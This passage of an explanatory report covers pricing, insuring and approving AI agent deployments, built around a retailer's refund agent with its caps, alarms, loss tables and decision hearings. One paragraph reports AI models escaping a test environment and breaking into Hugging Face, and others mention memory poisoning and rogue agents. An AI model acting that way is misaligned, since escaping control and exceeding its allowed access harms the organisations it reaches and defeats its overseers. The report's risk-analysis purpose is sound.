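The Agentic Risk Standard covers single transactions instead of a year's work, holding funds and settling claims for each one. The hold could help the retailer more than the claim payment. If the payment system held every refund for an hour, staff who noticed runaway refunds after 40 minutes could cancel all 1,200 transfers and prevent the $24 million loss. Customers would wait an hour longer for their money. Insurance on each refund would be less useful. Ordinary errors cost $0.12 per session on average, so an insurer that pays out half of its premiums would charge $0.24 per session, or $48,000 a year, to cover $24,000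 of losses that the retailer can easily bear.

### Exclusions and silent cover

Many businesses first look to the insurance they already have. A policy provides silent cover when its wording neither includes nor excludes AI, so nobody knows whether it will pay until someone makes a claim. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies not designed for them. The estimate comes from a study led by AIUC, which sells insurance designed for AI agents.

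Insurers have started to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which publishes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. By August, according to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups had filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover because a claimant wrongly said AI was involved.

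Insurers do not always use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. Some insurers instead set a lower limit for AI losses within a larger policy, or require customers to disclose how they use and govern AI. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that insurers with an approved exclusion could withdraw cover at a future renewal with little notice. The retailer's annual budget should therefore allow for losing its cover while the agent is still running.

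Business insurance already leaves wide gaps in cover for AI risks. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover is available for 13, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. Explicit AI cover may not fill these gaps. An endorsement from AXA XL, which adds AI risks to a cyber policy, applies to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not to users of services such as ChatGPT. The retailer could not rely on its model supplier to pay instead. OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under those terms, if the retailer paid $60,000 a year for its model, it could recover at most that amount of a $24 million loss.

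In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review with input from about 700 heads of information security then advised companies to check how their cyber and technology insurance policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. The retailer should ask its insurer to state in writing whether the refund agent counts as a user.

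The same month, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. OpenAI's acknowledgment of its part in the break-in cannot have prompted this work, because it came 11 days later. CSIS also argues that AI attacks undermine an assumption behind cyber insurance prices. Attackers used to need a skilled and costly team, so small businesses were hardly worth attacking. If an agent can do the work cheaply, a small retailer may become a target.

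The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and the retailer has to decide now with whatever cover it can get.

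### Building a larger market

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinated its work. It proposes eight components: incident data, catastrophe models, standards, contract design, risk selection, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. CSIS counts 37 co-authors, from AIUC, the broker Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND. AIUC already sells several of the things the paper recommends, and the two AI developers would benefit if insurers paid for some of the harm their models cause. These interests are a reason to look for support from other sources, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

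The study proposes an anonymous, voluntary database of AI incidents, modelled on one that pilots use to report near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers improve safety, also want standardised incident data, but they would make reporting compulsory. CSIS recommends voluntary reporting for routine incidents and compulsory reporting for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. If enough companies reported runaway payments and the number of agents they ran, the retailer could compare its 0.5% with a measured rate.

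CSIS also recommends that regulators agree on how broad exclusions should be and require insurers to state, for each type of policy, whether they cover AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risk starting in 2019. An AI rule would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but deployers would know which losses they had to bear.

It also proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five of them from July 2027. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop around for a lenient one, much as critics say of AIUC's auditors. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence, and that bills in some states would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would not stop a verifier from being lenient to keep a client.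 Fathom, the non-profit group that developed the idea, funded the CSIS research.

### Who could pay for a catastrophe

Even a well-informed insurer cannot cover every loss from a failure that affects all users of a model. If 10,000 businesses each had a $5 million policy like the retailer's and all claimed the full amount at once, insurers would owe $50 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses several ways to pay for the most extreme events, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure.

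A catastrophe bond raises money from investors in advance to cover losses from a defined catastrophe. The investors receive interest, but they lose some or all of their money if the catastrophe happens before the bond matures. Because the money has already been raised, payment doesn't depend on an insurer that may be insolvent by then. But investors will want a precise definition of the event and a credible estimate of its probability, and neither exists for AI catastrophes.

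The study suggests that the developers of leading models form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, to share each other's catastrophic losses. These developers know more about the risks than outside insurers do and would have a reason to check one another's safety. However, a mutual with a handful of members cannot spread a loss very far, and a weakness common to their models could affect several of them at once.

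The remaining option is a public backstop, in which the government pays for losses above a set level. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, after private insurers would not carry the largest losses alone. CSIS prefers the nuclear arrangement, in which the plant operator's own insurance pays first, then a pool funded by the whole industry, and then the government. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, the government would pay $29.5 billion of a $50 billion loss.

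The layers are meant to preserve the incentive to prevent losses. According to the study, the terrorism programme works in practice as a subsidy, and there is evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. An AI backstop could also encourage carelessness unless developers and insurers had to pay a large share of losses first. CSIS therefore wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but collect loss data before deciding its size.

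The law would also have to define which events qualify. Nuclear accidents happen at known sites, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. CSIS recommends that the law specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, the minimum total loss and which official certifies the event.

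A backstop might make insurers more willing to cover agents that share a model, and so reduce the part of the retailer's premium that pays for correlated losses. It would not pay for a runaway run at the retailer alone, because $24 million is far below any threshold under discussion.

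## Testing whether a risk estimate can be believed

An insurer's quote can show that a deployer's estimate is out of line with an outsider's, but usually not which part of it is wrong. To find that out, a reviewer has to check each input, which does not require expertise in machine learning. According to Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026), a sound figure rests on inputs that an outsider can dispute, such as the value of an asset, the time it takes to notice a failure, and whether anyone can undo an action. Nobody can dispute a proprietary score this way.

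### A reviewer's procedure

1. Trace each input to its source.
2. Vary the inputs that nobody has measured, and see how far the result moves. This is called sensitivity analysis.
3. Ask what evidence would have changed the figure.
4. Have someone without a stake in the decision rebuild the estimate.

Tracing begins with the list of what the agent can do. If the deployer's staff took the list from the systems that grant the agent's permissions, it shows the agent's current permissions. If they wrote it in a workshop, it may be out of date, because agents gather permissions as they take on new tasks, according to Kovrr. Kovrr sells software that builds such lists, but a deployer can check how its list was made without that software.

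The reviewer should also mark each frequency as measured, borrowed or judged. Kovrr accepts borrowed rates for some failures. For example, the theft of an agent's credential resembles other credential theft, for which companies have loss records. There are no such records for memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in what an agent stores between tasks.

For the refund agent without a cap or alarm, the reviewer might try a low and a high value for each input while leaving the others unchanged:

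| Input | Source | Values tried | Expected loss | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors in a year | Tests | 100 to 400 | $172,000 to $208,000 | $12.1 to $12.2 million |
| Yearly chance of a misread rule | Judgement | 10% to 40% | $164,000 to $224,000 | $12.1 to $12.2 million |
| Cost of a misread rule | Judgement | $50,000 to $550,000 | $154,000 to $254,000 | $12.1 to $12.4 million |
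| Time before anyone stops a runaway run | Assumption | 20 to 80 minutes | $124,000 to $304,000 | $6.1 to $24.1 million |
| Yearly chance of a runaway run | Judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 | $88,000 to $544,000 | $2.6 to $24.1 million |

The retailer estimated an expected loss of $184,000, assuming a runaway run once in 200 years. If one happens once in 50 years, the expected loss is $544,000, and 88% of it comes from the runaway run. That rate is only slightly above the highest of the five estimates the retailer collected, so the expected loss depends mainly on a guess. More tests of ordinary refunds would hardly change either measure. The retailer should spend its effort on the last two rows.

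Changing one input at a time can hide a dangerous combination. The agent still saves more than it loses if runaway runs happen once in 50 years, or if they last 80 minutes. If both are true, the expected loss is $1,024,000, more than the $900,000 saving. Both could easily be true at once, because a payment system failure might start a runaway run and also distract the staff who would have noticed it.

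For the third step, the reviewer can ask the estimators to write down, before a test, which results would make them raise their estimate. If they cannot name any, the estimate does not rest on evidence. The retailer's figure, for example, assumes two dropped connections a year and a runaway run after one drop in 400. If the agent started a runaway run in 12 of 1,200 simulated drops, the rate would be one in 100, and the yearly chance would rise to 2%, or once in 50 years.

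The person who rebuilds the estimate should receive the inputs and their sources but not the original estimate. People who know the expected answer tend to stop looking for mistakes once they reach it. Some organisations give this job to a permanent office, but a small retailer could ask its accountant. If the two results differ widely from the same inputs, the difference comes from the modellers' choices.

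### How earlier estimates of rare losses fared

Bank regulators faced this problem on a large scale with operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, mistakes and system failures. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced the advanced measurement approach for it in 2006, according to JD Supra. Under the rules in the Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a bank had to hold as much capital as its own model calculated, so a bank whose model gave a lower figure needed less capital.

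The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed that banks stop using their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against operational risk, and instead use a formula based on their accounts and past losses. It found that banks modelled the risk in so many different ways that their results were not comparable, and that this variation had weakened confidence in their capital ratios.

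Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope found in *Comments on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposal* that the formula does not respond properly when a bank's risk changes. Banks also kept their models. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article on Risk.net, reported that they planned to use them for Pillar 2, the part of the rules that covers a bank's own assessment of its risks. The regulators had rejected the models only as a common measure for all banks. The retailer can likewise use its loss table to compare its own options, but it would learn little by comparing its $184,000 with a figure another company calculated differently.

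NASA's working engineers and managers disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the chance of losing a Space Shuttle. The engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight and the managers at 1 in 100,000, according to *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

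Feynman's estimate for the main engines is traceable, so a critic can dispute any step in it. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of a surprise is at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Managers, by contrast, argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", although 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed.

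Managers also took reassurance from evidence that should have raised their estimate of the risk. The seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets were not supposed to erode at all, but on one flight hot gas eroded a seal to a third of its radius. Because an experiment had shown that a seal failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so it could have been three times as deep on the next one.

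The engineers were too optimistic as well. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces a later NASA calculation that put the risk on the first Shuttle flight at about 1 in 12. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after the Challenger and Columbia accidents revealed its main causes. A deployer therefore should not assume that an agent becomes safer just by running for a long time without an accident.

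IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* notes that NASA had preferred to rely on good design instead of quantitative risk analysis. It concludes that engineers should use such analysis more when ranking risks, and that there should be some launch criteria that no one can waive.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went through a similar dispute and kept its method. In 1975 it published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of reactor accidents by tracing the sequences of failures that could cause them. The NRC claimed in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Four years later it withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

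A review group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because data were scarce and partly because the analysts could not quantify failures with a common cause. Reviewers also had trouble following the study's reasoning, and the study's staff had evaded some valid criticism.

The NRC nevertheless supported wider use of the method, with restrictions. Its staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs, as long as they took the criticisms into account. They could not make those estimates the main basis for a decision, or calculate absolute failure rates without adequate data. An error that affects two designs equally does not change their ranking, as with the refund agent's ceilings.

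Later events supported the NRC's caution about the total. The study predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000 years, four times the predicted rate, with two in the first 4,000. The study had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, and risk analyses at the time did not cover operator errors like those at Chernobyl.

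Probabilistic risk assessment has remained in use. The NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2002) quotes a 1995 policy of using it more, as far as methods and data allowed. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the NRC completed a new "risk-informed" licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026.

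### The argument that nobody can price the tail risk of agents

Risk is harder to estimate for AI agents than for reactors and rockets, which change little from year to year. Agents have no stable record of failures, attackers adapt to their defences, and some of their failures may be of a kind nobody has thought of. A sceptic can conclude that any probability given for an agent's worst losses is made up.

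Carpenter and colleagues make the most fundamental version of this argument. In most fields, people know what can go wrong and only have to find out how often it happens. If a new drug might damage the liver, for example, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it can be. Even so, medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count such harm. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the relevant events for advanced AI. Probabilities apply to outcomes that someone can describe and tell apart, so without a list the calculation has no basis.

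Attackers can also make a risk estimate unreliable by adapting to safeguards. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accident such as a faulty update as a random shock, but they treat a deliberate attack as the attacker's choice. In their model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by concentrating on irreversible actions. A safeguard can therefore make a loss it does not cover more likely, and the probabilities calculated before it was installed then no longer apply. Even Kovrr, which sells risk estimates, says that no method can anticipate how attackers will adapt or price an unprecedented failure.

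These arguments are good reasons to distrust a single probability. But a deployer can often choose between options without one. The table shows the refund agent's results if the yearly chance of a runaway run is anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50:

| Safeguards | Safeguards plus expected loss | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $88,000 to $544,000 | $2,608,000 to $24,104,000 |
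| Alarm | $77,000 to $134,000 | $508,000 to $3,104,000 |
| Cap | $104,600 to $116,000 | $268,000 to $704,000 |
| Both | $114,075 to $115,500 | $225,500 to $254,000 |

The alarm costs $10,000 a year and cuts the cost of a runaway run by $21 million, so it pays for itself if such a run happens more than once in 2,100 years. All five people the retailer asked thought it would happen more often. Only the cap and alarm together keep the retailer's expected shortfall below $500,000 across the whole range.

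With both in place, the probability of a runaway run hardly matters. Even if one happened every year, the expected loss would be $139,000 and the expected shortfall $299,000.

Comparisons can still mislead if the failures missing from the table affect some options more than others. If the cap led attackers to steal customer records instead of money, the last two rows would look better than they should. Carpenter and colleagues write new scenarios and have underwriters price them, which can uncover some of these failures, but nobody can know how many remain.

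A deployer can also add a margin for failures that it has not thought of. Benjamin and colleagues, in work funded by NASA, compared known risks with total risks in rockets, reactors and other systems. Just before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle's real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. They suggest how much to add for a new system, as a multiple of its known risk:

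| Conditions | Added for unknown failures |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and its risk has levelled off | None |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | About 1 times |
| New technology, significant time pressure, safety comes first | About 2 times |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | About 4 times |
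| Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond past experience | Up to 9 times |

If the retailer is in a hurry and cares as much about cost as about safety, it would add four times the known 0.5%, for a total of 2.5% a year. If the unknown failures were as costly as a runaway run, the expected loss without safeguards would be $664,000. Most of the data come from space flight, so the multiple of four may be wrong for AI agents. Adding it is still easier to defend than adding nothing, which Benjamin and colleagues reserve for mature systems. The figure of 125 uses does not apply to an agent that completes more than 500 sessions a day, because one flight tests far more of a rocket than one refund tests of an agent.

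The sceptics' argument is strongest when the deployer has no cheap way to limit the damage. Suppose an agent must be able to delete a live database in one step, and the loss would ruin the company. The range of possible results is then as wide as the disagreement about the probability, and comparing safeguards will not narrow it. The deployer can only refuse the permission or have a person approve each use.

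### Pricing recovery instead of probability

When nobody can give even plausible extremes for a probability, Kovrr suggests estimating the cost of recovery instead. The deployer takes the list of everything the agent can touch from its worst-case analysis and adds up the cost of restoring each item.

For the refund agent with its cap and alarm, suppose the agent could also open the records of 20,000 customers before someone stopped it:

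| What the agent can touch | What recovery involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money it can send before the alarm stops it | Replacing all of it | $75,000 |
| The retailer's accounts | Correcting 150 payments, at half an hour each and $40 an hour | $3,000 |
| Records of 20,000 customers | Writing to each customer, at $2 each | $40,000 |
| Total | | $118,000 |

After the cost of the safeguards and the other expected losses, the agent saves $786,000 a year. The retailer could pay for a complete recovery six times a year and still save money. Without the cap and alarm, replacing the lost money alone would cost $24 million.

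The retailer can check these costs directly, unlike the chance of a runaway run. It can time an employee correcting a few payments, ask a mailing company for a quote, or restore a backup on a spare machine. Restoring the backup may also show that it does not work, which would be worth knowing whatever the chance of needing it.

However, the total does not show how often the retailer would have to pay it, so it is not enough to decide whether a $40,000 safeguard is worthwhile. A deployer that ranked risks by recovery cost alone might spend heavily to protect an expensive system that the agent is very unlikely to damage. The table also leaves out the business lost during recovery.

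Some harm can't be undone at any price. The $40,000 pays for letters to customers but doesn't make their records private again. The retailer should list such harm separately, because counting it in the total as the cost of the letters would understate it.

### Signs of a bad estimate

The easiest warning sign to spot is a single figure with no range. Even when analysts state a range, people who repeat the figure often leave the range out. A survey of NRC staff, which the agency's lawyer Lewis (1979) sent to a licensing appeal board, found that most NRC correspondence about the Reactor Safety Study did not properly qualify the study's uncertainties. The retailer could guard against this by always writing "$88,000 to $544,000" beside "$184,000".

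A reviewer should also be suspicious of any estimate that multiplies averages as if the factors were independent. That error left out more than two-thirds of the invoice agent's expected loss. The reviewer can ask whether one event, such as an attack, could make a failure more likely, larger and harder to notice at once.

Some estimates assume that someone will notice a failure at once. If the retailer assumed that staff would stop a runaway agent within a minute, its estimated maximum loss would fall from $24 million to $600,000, and its expected loss from $184,000 to $67,000. Kovrr recommends measuring how long detection takes. The retailer could stage a false alarm at night and use its staff's response time in the estimate.

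A deployer can also make a bad result look acceptable by choosing the limit after seeing the result. Feynman found an example in the blades of the Shuttle's fuel pumps. The original rule allowed a part to run for only half as long as two samples had run without failure. Inspectors then found cracks in blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the new limit. Officials later argued that a crack counted as a failure only if the blade broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

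The retailer would do the same if it calculated an expected shortfall of $12.1 million and then decided that it could accept $15 million. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the date the retailer set its limit with the date of the first estimate. If the limit came later, or changed after the estimate, the reviewer should ask what else changed in the business to justify it.

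## Making and recording the deployment decision

After estimating an agent's losses, a deployer can hold a hearing to decide whether to use the agent. The team that wants the agent makes a claim and presents evidence, a challenger looks for faults in both, and a judge with the authority to accept the loss decides.

### A claim, evidence, a challenger and a judge

The claim has to be specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong. "The refund agent is safe" is too vague. The retailer's team could instead claim that over the next year, at up to 200,000 sessions and with the $500 cap and 5-minute alarm in place, the expected shortfall for the worst 1% of years will be at most $2 million. Its evidence would include the list of permissions, the test results, the loss table and any insurers' quotes.

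US bank regulators called the challenger's job "effective challenge" in their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. They said it depends on the challenger's incentives, competence and influence. The retailer's accountant gains nothing from the launch, and the owner listens to her, but she may need an engineer's help to question the tests.

The judge must be able to accept the loss on the company's behalf. A customer-service manager with a yearly budget of $50,000 cannot accept a tail loss of $2 million, so in a small company the judge is usually the owner.

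The burden of proof falls on the team that wants the agent. If anyone who objected had to prove that the agent was dangerous, it would pass whenever nobody had looked hard enough. An agent with 300 clean tests could still cause 2,000 harmful sessions a year. The engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that the burden was reversed at the meeting on the night before the Challenger launch. He said the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe, and they could not.

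Requiring a lot of proof can also cost the retailer money. If it rejects a good agent, it gives up most of $900,000 a year, and its staff keep making $30,000 of mistaken refunds. The amount of proof required should therefore depend on how much damage the agent could do.

### Tiers of scrutiny

Most organisations cannot hold a full hearing for every agent, so they sort agents into tiers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a tiering system in November 2026. This framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is meant to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which the US government now calls super intelligence.

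Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes two of the framework's four illustrative tiers. The lowest, Tier 4, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. The highest, Tier 1, covers uses in which the AI has significant autonomy and could affect customers or money. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, examiners may also consider whether anyone can reverse an action and how far the system's permissions extend. They may look more closely at payment agents, which would include the refund agent if a bank ran it.

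An agent's technical sophistication does not determine its tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

The retailer could sort its own agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius:

| Agent | Autonomy | Can the retailer undo its actions? | Ceiling on losses | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
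| Drafts replies for staff to send | Staff approve every reply | Staff can discard a draft | One customer's complaint | The manager completes a checklist |
| Issues $50 vouchers | Acts alone | Yes, until customers spend them | $60,000 | A colleague reviews the tests and loss table |
| Sends refunds | Acts alone | It recovers about a fifth of false refunds | $24,000,000 | Full hearing |

The deployer should first consider how much damage an agent could do. For example, an agent that sends delivery updates acts on its own and cannot recall a message, but a wrong update does little damage. Autonomy and reversibility matter more as the possible loss grows.

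The retailer should also choose the tier based on what the credential permits without safeguards. The cap and alarm lower the refund agent's ceiling to $75,000, but the hearing still has to establish whether they work. If the team could count them in advance, it could avoid the hearing by relying on an alarm that the hearing was meant to test. For the same reason, ten agents that share one payment account should be reviewed as a single proposal.

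### Setting the limit before seeing the results

The person who sets the risk limit should be accountable for any loss and gain nothing from this launch. They should base the limit on how large a loss the organisation can survive. A $3 million loss would leave the retailer unable to pay its suppliers, so its owner might set the limit at $2 million for the worst 1% of years and record it in a dated document before the team produces an estimate.

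This order still lets the owner use shadow prices, as long as the owner treats $2 million as a maximum. Shadow prices show what each stricter limit would cost, and they can be calculated only after the loss table is finished. If the table shows that a limit of $500,000 costs little more, the owner can tighten the limit. Loosening the limit because the agent failed would defeat its purpose.

The OCC does not expect banks to set a separate limit for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the framework's guidance to examiners that banks "are not required to define a separate SI risk appetite". A bank can instead count an agent's losses against its existing limits for fraud or system failures. This helps the bank keep track of its total risk, which could grow unnoticed if AI had a separate allowance.

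### Requiring the bound to pass

An estimate can fall below the limit by luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require a confidence bound to pass, and they describe how to apply this rule to tail losses:

1. Before seeing the results, fix the loss function, which assigns a loss to each case. Also fix the tail level (such as the worst 1%), the tolerance B and the confidence level (such as 95%).
2. Choose the rules for human review on one set of cases, then freeze them.
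3. Run the agent under those rules on a new set of N cases and record the loss L in each.
4. Estimate the expected shortfall for the worst share *a* of cases, by finding the value of η that makes this expression smallest: η + (1 ÷ (*a* × N)) × Σ max(L − η, 0).
5. Draw N cases at random from the new set, allowing repeats, and calculate the expected shortfall again. Do this many times, and take the figure that 95% of the results do not exceed as the upper bound.
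6. Approve the agent on this test only if the upper bound is no higher than B.

In step 4, the best η is the loss at which the worst share of cases begins. The rest of the expression adds the average amount by which losses in those cases exceed η.

Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 tests and three of them lose $500 each. The worst 1% is 30 tests, so the estimated expected shortfall is $1,500 ÷ 30, or $50 per session. About 95% of the random redraws contain six losses or fewer, which gives an upper bound of $100. If the retailer had fixed its tolerance at $75, the agent would fail because the upper bound exceeds that limit, even though the estimate is below it.

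Redrawing works poorly for rare failures because it can only repeat losses already in the tests. If none of the 3,000 tests failed, redrawing would give an upper bound of $0. But by the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in 3,000, which at $500 per failure means an expected shortfall of $50. With three failures, redrawing gives a bound of $100, while an exact calculation gives about $129. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that tail estimates are weak when few cases fall in the tail. They would report the number of cases behind the estimate and, if there are too few, declare the evidence insufficient instead of relaxing the limit.

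Their experiments apply the rule to reliability, not tail loss. In the hospital audit test, each system stated its confidence in each answer. The review policy accepted answers above a confidence cut-off and sent the rest to a clinician, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. They chose the cut-off on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. A system qualified if the lower bound on the combined reliability of system and clinician was at least 76%.

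| System | Answers sent for review | Estimated reliability | 95% lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Yes, with every answer reviewed |

GLM-5.2 would have passed if only its estimate had counted. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its stated confidence predicted less reliably which answers were wrong. Gemini qualified only because people checked everything, so using it saved no review.

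Developers can avoid many of these failures by aiming higher than the target. When the researchers chose cut-offs that just met each target on the first set of cases, only 46% of the policies qualified on the second set. Aiming five percentage points higher raised that share to 95%.

The results depend on how accurate clinicians are assumed to be. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed accuracy from 90% to 80%, the average share of answers sent for review rose from 53% to 76%. They also calculated how accurate reviewers had to be for each policy to qualify. The policy for Sonnet 5 would qualify if reviewers were right at least 67.7% of the time, while the policy for another system, GPT-5.6-Luna, would require 89%. A judge can compare these thresholds with the reviewers' actual record.

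### The verdict on the refund agent

Ordinary tests almost never include a runaway payment run, so the retailer has to apply the rule to its loss table. The table shows the losses for each version of the agent if runaway runs happen at the estimated rate of once in 200 years, and if they happen once in 50 years, the highest rate the reviewer tried. The higher rate is a cautious judgement rather than a statistical bound.

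| Safeguards | Net saving a year | Expected shortfall, once in 200 years | Expected shortfall, once in 50 years | Within $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $716,000 | $12,144,000 | $24,104,000 | No |
| Alarm | $811,000 | $1,644,000 | $3,104,000 | Only at the lower rate |
| Cap | $793,000 | $444,000 | $704,000 | Yes |
| Cap and alarm | $786,000 | $231,500 | $254,000 | Yes |

Without the cap or alarm, the agent would save $716,000 in an average year but fail the limit by a wide margin. It would pass only if runaway runs happened less often than once in about 1,340 years, and none of the five people the retailer asked estimated a rate that low.

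The alarm alone is the most profitable choice, so the team may well propose it. The team could support the lower rate with 1,200 clean simulations of a dropped payment connection, but the challenger could answer that these cover only one way for a run to start. The expected shortfall would also rise to about $2.7 million if one alarm in ten went unanswered.

The alarm lowers the expected shortfall, but a runaway run could still cost the full $3 million, which the retailer cannot survive. The owner should therefore set a second limit, on the largest loss from any one event.

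The cap meets both limits. Even if a runaway run happened every year, the expected shortfall would be $824,000. Adding the alarm costs $7,375 a year more than it saves on average, but it gives the retailer a second defence if someone lifts the cap.

The challenger's one remaining strong objection is that the loss table omits a steady error of $500 in every session. Such an error might not trigger the cap or the alarm, and total losses would exceed $2 million on the eighth day. Before the agent goes live, the judge should require a daily limit on total payments, set slightly above the refunds of a busy day.

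The judge can approve the agent, approve it with restrictions, transfer part of the risk, or refuse it. The judge approves the refund agent with three restrictions: the cap, the alarm and the daily limit. The agent would save about $786,000 a year, minus the cost of running the daily limit.

The retailer could instead transfer some of the risk by buying the alarm and a $3 million policy above a $250,000 retention. The premium would be about $28,000, assuming the insurer pays out half of its premiums in claims. The expected shortfall would be $237,000 and the net saving about $797,000, slightly more than with the cap and alarm. However, the policy would not cover the other $21 million if nobody answered the alarm, and the payout might come too late to pay suppliers.

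The judge should refuse an agent if no affordable version meets the limits. For example, if the retailer needed the agent to send $20,000 transfers on its own, no cap could make the loss small. The judge should distinguish a refusal for lack of evidence from a finding that the agent is too dangerous, because further tests could change only the first.

### Safety cases and the decision record

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For the refund agent, part of the case might look like this:

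| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer can exceed $500 | The live payment system refuses a $501 test transfer | One employee can raise the cap alone |
| Someone stops a burst of payments within 5 minutes | Timed drills, including at night | The person on call cannot switch off the credential |
| Total payments cannot exceed the daily limit | A test that tries to go over it | Refunds also leave through a second account |

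The last column gives the challenger somewhere to start. It also makes the team look for evidence against its own claims.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer can make for the safety of an advanced AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The retailer relies on the first two, so it does not have to prove that the agent means well or understands every refund rule, which would be much harder.

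An argument that depends on several claims can be less certain than any one of them. If a case needs three claims to be true and the writer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85%. The refund agent's defence against a runaway run is more reliable, because the cap keeps the loss within the limit even if the alarm fails. The judge should most closely examine the claims that the conclusion cannot do without.

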